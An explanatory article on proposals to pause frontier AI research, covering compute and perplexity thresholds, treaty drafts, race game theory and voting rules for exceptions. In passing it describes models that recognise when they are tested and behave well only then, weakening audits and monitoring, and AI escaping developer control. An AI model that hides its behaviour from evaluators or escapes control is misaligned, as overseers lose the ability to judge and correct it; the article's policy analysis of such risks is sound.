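# Moratoria on Frontier AI Research: Scope, Unanimous Exceptions, Precedents and the 2023 Pause Letter

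## What a moratorium on AI capabilities research is

A moratorium is a rule that temporarily stops a named activity, either for a period or until a stated condition is met. A moratorium on frontier AI capabilities research would stop work that makes the most powerful general-purpose AI systems more capable. Biologists have followed moratoria on some genetic experiments, and nuclear powers have followed them on weapons tests. The best-known proposal for AI is an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause for six months. Some AI companies paused parts of their own work in 2026. Supporters argue that developers are learning to build powerful systems faster than they are learning to make them safe. Opponents reply that a pause would favour less careful competitors and delay large benefits.

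A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. Instead of setting the weights by hand, a developer feeds the network data, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the target, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This computation is called a training run.

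The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described this stage as training a predictor on a very large body of data and argued that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that results.

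Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers then add software that lets the model search the web, use tools or carry out long tasks. Running the finished model is called inference, and many recent models perform better when they get more computation at this stage to work through a problem before answering.

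Three inputs drive AI progress: computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate on record, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which draws on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 30,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would need between three and four months. The compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, but about half of those models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

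### Why compute has stood in for capability, and how loosely

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which tends to make the model better at most things. Regulators would rather target dangerous abilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until after training, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. By contrast, developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before they start, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists both strengths but advises against using compute as the only measure.

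The advice is sound, because compute and capability are only loosely linked. GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, even though OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods that could partly replace pretraining. In its rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old post-training.

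Better data and algorithms weaken the link further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each pairing of public model designs and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data raised the efficiency of compute 12-fold and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly a hundred million times less compute than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact ratios may not hold at the frontier, but better data and designs almost certainly raise efficiency there too. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

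Pachocki has proposed a different yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form. Pretraining loss captures gains from data and algorithms that a count of operations misses, but it does not capture gains made after pretraining. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit on pretraining loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has mattered again since February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated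 that loss has been falling about seven times faster since then than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Capabilities research, safety research and use

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Examples include designing a more efficient training algorithm, assembling a better dataset and training a larger model. Safety research aims to make systems safer or better understood, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities or working out what goes on inside them. Using an existing model is neither, so a moratorium on capabilities research alone would still allow it.

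The line between capabilities research and safety research is blurry. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, but also to be honest and harmless. A moratorium that forbade it would take away one of developers' main tools for making models behave, while exempting it as safety work would allow a great deal of capabilities progress. The phrase "main effect" doesn't settle such cases by itself, so somebody has to judge them.

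The famous training runs are only part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users. The best breakdown of the research and training half is for 2024, when most of that compute went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced models. A rule that stopped only the largest runs could therefore allow most of a laboratory's research to continue, including the experiments that make the next large run more efficient.

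### Four questions that define a moratorium

People who favour "a pause" can mean very different things by it. To understand a proposal, one has to know what it forbids, whom it binds, who may grant exceptions and what ends it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, favours a worldwide "Halt" to both the development and the deployment of frontier systems, which is wider than a moratorium on research. The Halt would end when the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, and MIRI thinks that might take decades. The definition does not mention exceptions. The 2023 letter, by contrast, addressed laboratories, covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and named a period of six months.

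The rule for granting exceptions greatly affects what a moratorium allows. Suppose a laboratory wants to train one model above the limit because its method for supervising AI can only be shown to work on a stronger system. If every party to the moratorium must consent (a unanimous exception), a single holdout can block useful safety work. A single-actor rule lets any party go ahead on its own judgment, so the most optimistic party in effect decides for everyone.

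The end of a moratorium is at least as hard to design. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith expects green-lighting to be harder for states to organise, because an international body could hardly evaluate a new system unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets. States could red-light first and plan the rest later, but if some progress continues despite the halt, they may soon have to decide how to proceed safely.

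### Bans, slowdowns, licences and conditional commitments

Several other policies go under the name "pause", and they work differently.

A permanent ban makes no provision for work to resume. An example would be a treaty that outlawed machines more intelligent than people forever. A slowdown lets work continue at a lower speed. A law might, for instance, allow developers to enlarge their biggest training run by at most half each year. A licensing system permits work case by case, so a company could submit its safety plan to an agency and begin training as soon as the agency approves it. A conditional commitment lets work continue until a danger or some other trigger appears. Pachocki, for example, proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

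In practice, moratoria overlap with bans, licensing systems and conditional commitments. A moratorium is effectively a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it, and it is close to a licensing system if exceptions are granted freely. It differs from a conditional commitment mostly in its default. Under a moratorium, work stops until someone shows that it can safely resume, whereas under a conditional commitment it continues until someone shows that the trigger has been met. When evidence about a risk is thin, as it often is with AI, both are hard to show, so whichever default is in force tends to persist.

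### Why rivals who would all prefer to stop may continue

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, must each choose whether to stop or continue. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each cell and higher numbers better. A developer who continues while the other stops gets *x*.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| **A continues** | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer stopping together (3 each) to racing together (1 each). But if A expects B to continue, A should continue too, because stopping alone brings 0 and racing brings 1. B reasons the same way, so both can end up in a race that neither wanted. A company could plausibly lose out by stopping alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 without scaling it further partly because competition from rivals such as Anthropic threatened its revenue and left it little time.

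The rest of the analysis depends on *x*. If *x* is greater than 3, say 4, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by continuing no matter what B does, even if A is certain that B will stop. Trust can't solve that in a single round. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of 2 for continuing, which would cut the 4 to 2, and there has to be some way to catch a violator.

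If *x* is less than 3, say 2, the table describes an assurance game. Each developer wants to stop if the other does, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will stop. Stopping brings A an average of 3*p*, and continuing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should stop when *p* is above one half. This threshold rises as the payoff from stopping alone falls. If that payoff is −4 instead of 0, as it might be for a state that fears military defeat, A should stop only when *p* is above five sixths. In such a game, verification, meaning the parties' ability to check on each other, can provide most of the assurance they need to stop, without any penalty for continuing.

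The game that the real contest resembles depends largely on what the players believe about the danger. A developer who expects to keep control of a far superior system, and to win a market or a war with it, will assign a high value to *x*. MIRI regards loss of control as the default result if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and someone who agrees will see no benefit in building it first. Arguments about risk therefore also bear on whether rivals can cooperate, and rivals who disagree about the risk may be playing different games.

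The table leaves out repeated dealings, in which a rival can respond to cheating later, so it may make cooperation look harder than it is. It also leaves out the other players, which makes cooperation look easier. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover five leading American developers. Suppose each faces the assurance game with *x* at 2, and that one developer continuing would spoil the pause for the rest. If each thinks every rival is 80% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four rivals stop is only about 41%, so all five continue.

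## Defining what is forbidden: computation, capability and research

Rivals can rely on each other to stop only if they agree on what is forbidden. A moratorium therefore needs limits that developers can recognize before they exceed them and that others can check. Drafters have tried limiting the computation in a training run, limiting the abilities a model may have, forbidding an outcome such as superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), and forbidding certain kinds of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), the most detailed draft, relies mainly on limiting computation and research, because limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

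### What "more powerful than GPT-4" leaves open

The 2023 letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That threshold is easy to understand but hard to apply as a rule. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count or training compute, so outsiders can't compare other models with it on either measure. If "powerful" refers to ability, somebody has to choose the tests, and a new model might write better code than GPT-4 but worse French. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4 after its release, so the rule would have to name a version.

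The campaign group PauseAI (2024) tried to fill these gaps. Its proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. It exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

The two numerical limits are easy to apply, but they miss a lot. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion parameters and took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it falls below both, although it reasons much better than the original GPT-4 did. Only the expectation test would cover it, but PauseAI doesn't specify whose expectation counts, and a developer who wants to go ahead has an incentive to underestimate what the model will be able to do.

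### Banning an outcome

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025) argues that banning superintelligence itself would not work as law. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) If a rule forbids any AI that could lead to human extinction, nobody can prove a breach until it is too late to enforce the rule. Lawmakers usually deal with such dangers by forbidding an earlier step. The essay's model is nuclear control, with its figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The plutonium and uranium figures are amounts whose diversion inspectors aim to detect, and the missile figures come from export guidelines, so none of them is strictly a ban. But they show that governments can work with a concrete quantity more easily than with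 "weapons that might end humanity".

The blogger tsvibt (2024) asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* whether a fuzzy definition really rules out a ban. Courts apply fuzzy definitions all the time, for instance when they separate murder from manslaughter. The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, and that companies facing only fines will do as much as a vague rule lets them, as multinationals do with tax.

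That answer defeats a ban that rests on the fuzzy definition alone, but it has less force when the ban also sets precise limits, as the MIRI draft does. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They then add a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to show what the finished model could have done. The definition of superintelligence mostly explains what the limits are for, which helps when officials have to revise them.

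### Testing for abilities

The same lawyer expects companies to find ways around any limit on compute and would prefer to ban dangerous abilities, since those are what people worry about. Examples include an AI system copying itself without help or systematically deceiving people.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limits on capability would be ideal, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, by which time it may be impossible to contain. A model can also score low because testers failed to bring out its abilities. Testing at intervals during training would help, since inspectors could stop a run partway, but developers couldn't use those tests to decide whether to start the run.

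*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended that regulators use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, then use capability tests to decide what the developer must do. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way, with a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

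A threshold used as a filter can be crude, because a developer whose harmless model is caught loses only some time to tests and paperwork. The same threshold has to be much more accurate in a moratorium, where a harmless model above it never gets built and a dangerous one below it may be built with little or no supervision.

### The numbers in the drafts

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit the code, the data and a compute estimate and get approval, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models but may not train them further in any run above 10²³ FLOP.

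The draft also requires the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The training limits are very low by current standards. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times the maximum training compute. A run at the maximum would cost around a million dollars, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. MIRI doesn't think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it sets the limit below them because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It admits that even a limit of 10²⁴ is a gamble.

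*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had put the ban at the same level two years earlier. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher, drafted a scheme with two thresholds but gave no figures for them. Inspectors would watch any run above the "Frontier" threshold and could pause it. A run above the higher "Horizon" threshold would need a special exception, which the international parties would have to approve unanimously.

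| Draft | Needs approval or oversight | Forbidden by default | How the limits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | above 10²¹ FLOP | above 10²⁴ FLOP | review at least once a year |
| Dalrymple | above "Frontier" | above "Horizon" | up slightly each day, down after discoveries that save compute |
| PauseAI | above a set size, e.g. 10⁹ parameters | above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹² parameters, or expected to beat GPT-4 | no schedule |
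| Scher and colleagues | above 10²² FLOP | above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for later training) | a technical body proposes changes and can make urgent ones for 30 days |

Miotti's treaty uses the same figure of 10²⁴, but it forbids people to possess or use larger systems as well as to develop them, so today's leading chatbots would have to be switched off. It also bans AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, which some people would say describes the models of 2026.

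The drafts also define a FLOP differently. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the shorter formats are faster but less precise. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, so on a literal reading the treaty would cover little of it. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting either 16-bit equivalents or raw operations, whichever total is higher. Dalrymple would weight operations by format, counting an 8-bit multiplication as 1 and a 32-bit one as 1.3.

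The MIRI limits apply to each training run, not to a model's total. A developer could take an existing model and give it a hundred further runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, none of which needs approval. Together they would use 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit for a single run of later training. An enforcement body would surely object, but the definitions contain no explicit rule for adding up the runs.

Dalrymple's accounting includes all the computation in a model's ancestry since September 2021, even that of other models which produced some of its training data. This requires a great deal of bookkeeping. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI, so a developer who collected it would have to trace which models wrote it, or else use only data that provably existed before the cut-off.

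### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 16-bit format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Then the time needed for each limit is:

- 10²² FLOP: about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10²³ FLOP: about 181 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP: about 1,810 days, or five years

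Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored range within weeks, but would need about five years to reach the ban. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days for 10²² and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100. Their estimates are the better ones to plan for, since a cheat would use the fastest method available. Two years is still a long time to run a secret project, but it leaves a much smaller margin of safety than five.

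### How a fixed limit erodes

All these times assume that methods stand still. Let *C* be a fixed compute limit and *h* the time in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by half. After a time *t*, a run at the limit is worth as much as a run of

*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

would have been at the start. This is its effective compute.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, which makes *h* about 7.6 months. At that rate, a training run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could after five years match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The small-model experiments of Patel and Han imply a slower pace, with *h* around 13 months if the gains from data and design multiply. MIRI has said that more recent data point to a pace much faster than threefold a year. So 7.6 months is a reasonable central figure, but I wouldn't be surprised if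 it were off by half in either direction.

On these numbers, the GPT-4 line has eroded badly. If we use PauseAI's 10²⁵ FLOP as a stand-in for what GPT-4 needed in March 2023, and efficiency has tripled every year since, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under ten months. To give the same protection after three years, the hardware limit would also have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

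Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Ordinary progress would take almost two years to achieve the same reduction.

METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in 2026, which suggests another jump that year. Across 13 models, Cotra and Denain estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. These rates don't give a new value for *h*, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better methods.

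The jump may not last. The forum user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and computing power at once. This explanation fits the timing well, and if it's right, the pace should slow again. But a treaty body that had extrapolated from 2022–2025 would still have failed to predict the jump. A compute limit would have blocked the gains from larger runs but not those from research.

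Drafters can respond by lowering the limit as methods improve, which Miotti's treaty anticipates. They can't do this forever, because a low enough limit would cover ordinary computing. The alternatives are to measure the capabilities that training produces instead of the computation it uses, or to slow the research that improves the methods.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 takes the first of those routes. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity on a passage of *N* tokens is

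−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear as models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well in that range and models to notice more often when they are being tested. The safety milestone for crossing one of his common limits could be, for example, a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

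OpenAI would cross that narrow window in about eleven months at the pace METR measured before 2026, but in less than seven weeks at the pace since February. A safety milestone that needs a year of research would cause a delay lasting most of that year, so the commitment would face serious commercial pressure almost immediately.

A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on compute, because perplexity reflects gains in efficiency. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller training runs and track it during a large one, so they can stop at the limit, which they can't do with most tests of ability.

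Comparing laboratories is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the first scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.60, so the second appears to have gone far past Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same test text and nobody trained on it. However, OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which it would probably not want to give to competitors.

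Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure and which brings its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises another objection, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. A developer might also stop pretraining just short of the limit, then train the model on the remaining data and call that stage post-training.

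Omitting reinforcement learning is the most serious of these problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced the acceleration to reasoning models.

Loss can also depart from its trend when measured capability does not, as happened in 2026 with OpenAI's loss and two capability indices. METR researchers have suggested that differences in how well models use additional output tokens may explain the gap, but this is only a hypothesis so far (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's objections make those other measurements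 essential, and they would have to cover post-training at a minimum.

### Restricting the research itself

A limit on loss, like a limit on compute, lets people keep inventing better methods and save them for later. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although they think doing so is normally a bad idea. With *h* at 7.6 months, ten years of progress would multiply the effective value of a fixed limit about 59,000-fold, compared with about tenfold if restrictions stretched *h* to three years.

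Their draft covers training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international office would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

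American nuclear law offers a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled, and AI research is far more widely spread than bomb design was. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work.

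A lot depends on words like "significantly" and "dramatically", which the draft leaves to the office to interpret. Some cases would test it.

Suppose a researcher examines the inner workings of a small model for signs of deception and discovers that half of its computation does nothing useful. This is interpretability research, a branch of safety research, but publishing the result would let everyone train with half the compute, a gain that takes 7.6 months at the usual pace of progress. The draft's test depends on a method's effect, regardless of the researcher's aim, so the office could prohibit publication. Governments would also have to provide a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries. A sensible office would restrict the finding but let the research continue, since understanding models is one of the main purposes of a pause. Even so, some researchers would probably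 avoid questions whose answers they might not be able to publish.

Distributed training is easier to decide. Hospitals can use it to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. But a method that worked well over ordinary internet connections could also link a hundred sites with 16 H100s each, all small enough to escape registration. With no loss of efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, instead of the five years one site would need. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, but an inspector who visited any one site would see nothing wrong. The scheme depends on large training runs needing large, visible clusters, so there is a strong case for restricting methods that remove that need, though the hospitals could keep the techniques they already have.

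A medical model that finds tumours in scans raises no difficulty if it is small, and the draft's technical body could grant a carve-out for one that needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that reads a patient's records, searches the literature and produces a reasoned diagnosis is harder to deal with, because its developer would probably start from a general language model and improve its reasoning, and the improvement could carry over to programming or chemistry. One possible check is to swap the medical data for data from another field and see whether the method works just as well. This would expose general research presented as medical work, but it would also catch much harmless work, because useful machine-learning techniques tend to transfer between fields.

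Models that people are still free to use may be the hardest case. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques such as prompting, which get more from a finished model without changing its parameters, although its commentary counts better inference algorithms among the advances to prevent. More importantly, existing models might do the prohibited research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that once models were capable enough, governments would need to control how people run them as well as how they train them. That judgment now looks outdated. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A moratorium that began today would probably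 have to restrict what people may ask existing models to work on.

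## Who may grant an exception: unanimity compared with other voting rules

Any limit strict enough to matter will sometimes forbid work that the parties want done, such as testing safety methods on a stronger model. An exception would permit only that work while the moratorium stays in force, so it is a much smaller step than ending the moratorium.

A unanimous exception requires the consent of every party with a vote, while a single-actor rule lets one party grant an exception without anyone else's consent. Several options fall between these two. A majority rule requires more than half of the voters, and a supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as four out of five. The parties can also delegate the decision to an expert body, whose members then need their own voting rule. Frontier developers already work under something close to a single-actor rule, since each decides for itself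 what to train.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single-actor rule causes trouble even when everyone is careful and public-spirited. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse and illustrate it with twenty advanced countries, any of which could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one judges the opposite and goes ahead. The twenty estimates of the net benefit may be right on average, but only the most optimistic one has any effect, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually too high.

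The paper's real cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

In the paper's mathematical model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each actor sees *V* plus a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1) and goes ahead if the total is positive. When *V* is −1, a single actor makes the wrong choice about 16% of the time. If each of *N* actors errs independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

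1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which comes to about 50% for four actors and 58% for five.

The curse also works in reverse. If any actor can block a project, the actor with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and five actors with vetoes would block a good project (*V* = +1) in 58% of cases. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Unanimity therefore replaces a bias towards action with a bias towards inaction, which is an improvement only if wrongful approvals do more harm than wrongful refusals.

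Actors can correct for the unilateralist's curse without voting. Each asks what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the project, and demands stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 1, rather than 0. But this works only if the others do it too, and an AI company that thinks its rivals are reckless has little reason to hold back. A majority vote is simpler and does nearly as well in the model as perfect information would, because outliers don't affect the middle estimate.

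*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that lone actors do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateralism helped. Mavericks are most valuable when other people can undo their mistakes. That is usually possible with a bad theory, but it may not be with an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, so the history of science offers only weak support for letting a single actor grant an exception.

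### Five independent voters

Take five parties who vote independently on each request. Each wrongly approves a dangerous project with probability 0.1 and rightly approves a safe one with probability 0.8. Under majority rule, the chance that a dangerous project passes is the chance of three, four or five mistaken approvals:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The same method gives the other figures.

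| Approvals needed | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one (single-actor) | 41% | nearly 100% |
| Three of five (majority) | 0.9% | 94% |
| Four of five (supermajority) | 0.05% | 74% |
| All five (unanimity) | 0.001% | 33% |

Replacing the single-actor rule with majority voting provides most of the protection. Requiring unanimity stops nearly all the remaining dangerous projects, but it also blocks about two thirds of the safe ones.

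Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous project does relative to the good a safe one does. If half of all requests are dangerous, a four-out-of-five rule beats a simple majority once this ratio exceeds about 25, and unanimity beats four out of five only once it exceeds about 910. If only one request in ten is dangerous, both thresholds are nine times higher. Someone who thinks a mistaken approval could lead to human extinction will put the ratio well above these thresholds, but for a slightly oversized medical model it would be far below them.

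### When voters make the same mistake

Real voters would probably not err independently. All five might rely on the same safety tests or the applicant's description of the project. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, every inspector who reads the results is likely to draw the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose half of each voter's errors come from a common source. For a dangerous project, there is then a 5% chance that something misleads all five voters at once. Otherwise the voters err independently, just often enough to keep each one's overall error rate at 10%. Unanimity now lets through 5.0% of dangerous projects, up from 0.001% when all errors were independent, and majority rule lets through 5.1%. Requiring unanimity therefore adds almost no safety, but it still blocks many more safe projects. If the voters also share half of their errors about safe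 projects, unanimity approves 50% of those projects and majority rule approves 89%.

Ten more parties who read the same test results would leave the 5.0% unchanged, but one more party with its own tests, and errors independent of the others', would cut it to 0.5%. People designing a moratorium should therefore put at least as much effort into getting separate evidence as into adding vetoes.

Bribery or pressure can also produce agreement. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts that may have been captured, where a unanimous verdict might reflect either overwhelming evidence or corruption. One solution is to acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict, a rule the paper attributes to the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea. A moratorium could hardly reject every exception that all parties support, but an unusually quick and unanimous approval might justify an audit.

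### Voting against one's own evidence

Strategic voting can also weaken a unanimity rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty, so a rational juror votes as if they had. On a jury of twelve, eleven guilty votes are strong evidence, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may still vote guilty. When every juror reasons like this, the votes carry less information, and unanimity can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury.

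Approving an exception corresponds to convicting. In the example of five independent voters, with half of all requests dangerous, a party whose inspectors have reported against a project can change the outcome with its veto only if the other four approve. Four approvals are 8⁴, or 4,096, times as likely for a safe project as for a dangerous one, while the bad report is 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous one. Together, they make the odds about 910 to 1 that the project is safe. If the others are voting honestly, the party should therefore approve the project despite its inspectors' report, unless the possible harm is more than about 910 times the possible benefit.

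The parties won't all vote honestly, since they face the same incentive. If the ratio of harm to benefit is 100, they reach an equilibrium when each one approves about 9% of the projects its inspectors advise against. Dangerous projects then pass about 18 times as often as they would with honest voting, but still only 0.018% of the time. Above a ratio of 910, honest voting is in every party's interest. So strategic voting does the least damage when the ratio is very high, which is also when the case for unanimity is strongest. Above about 33,000 (8⁵), even five honest approvals aren't enough evidence, and the parties should grant no exceptions.

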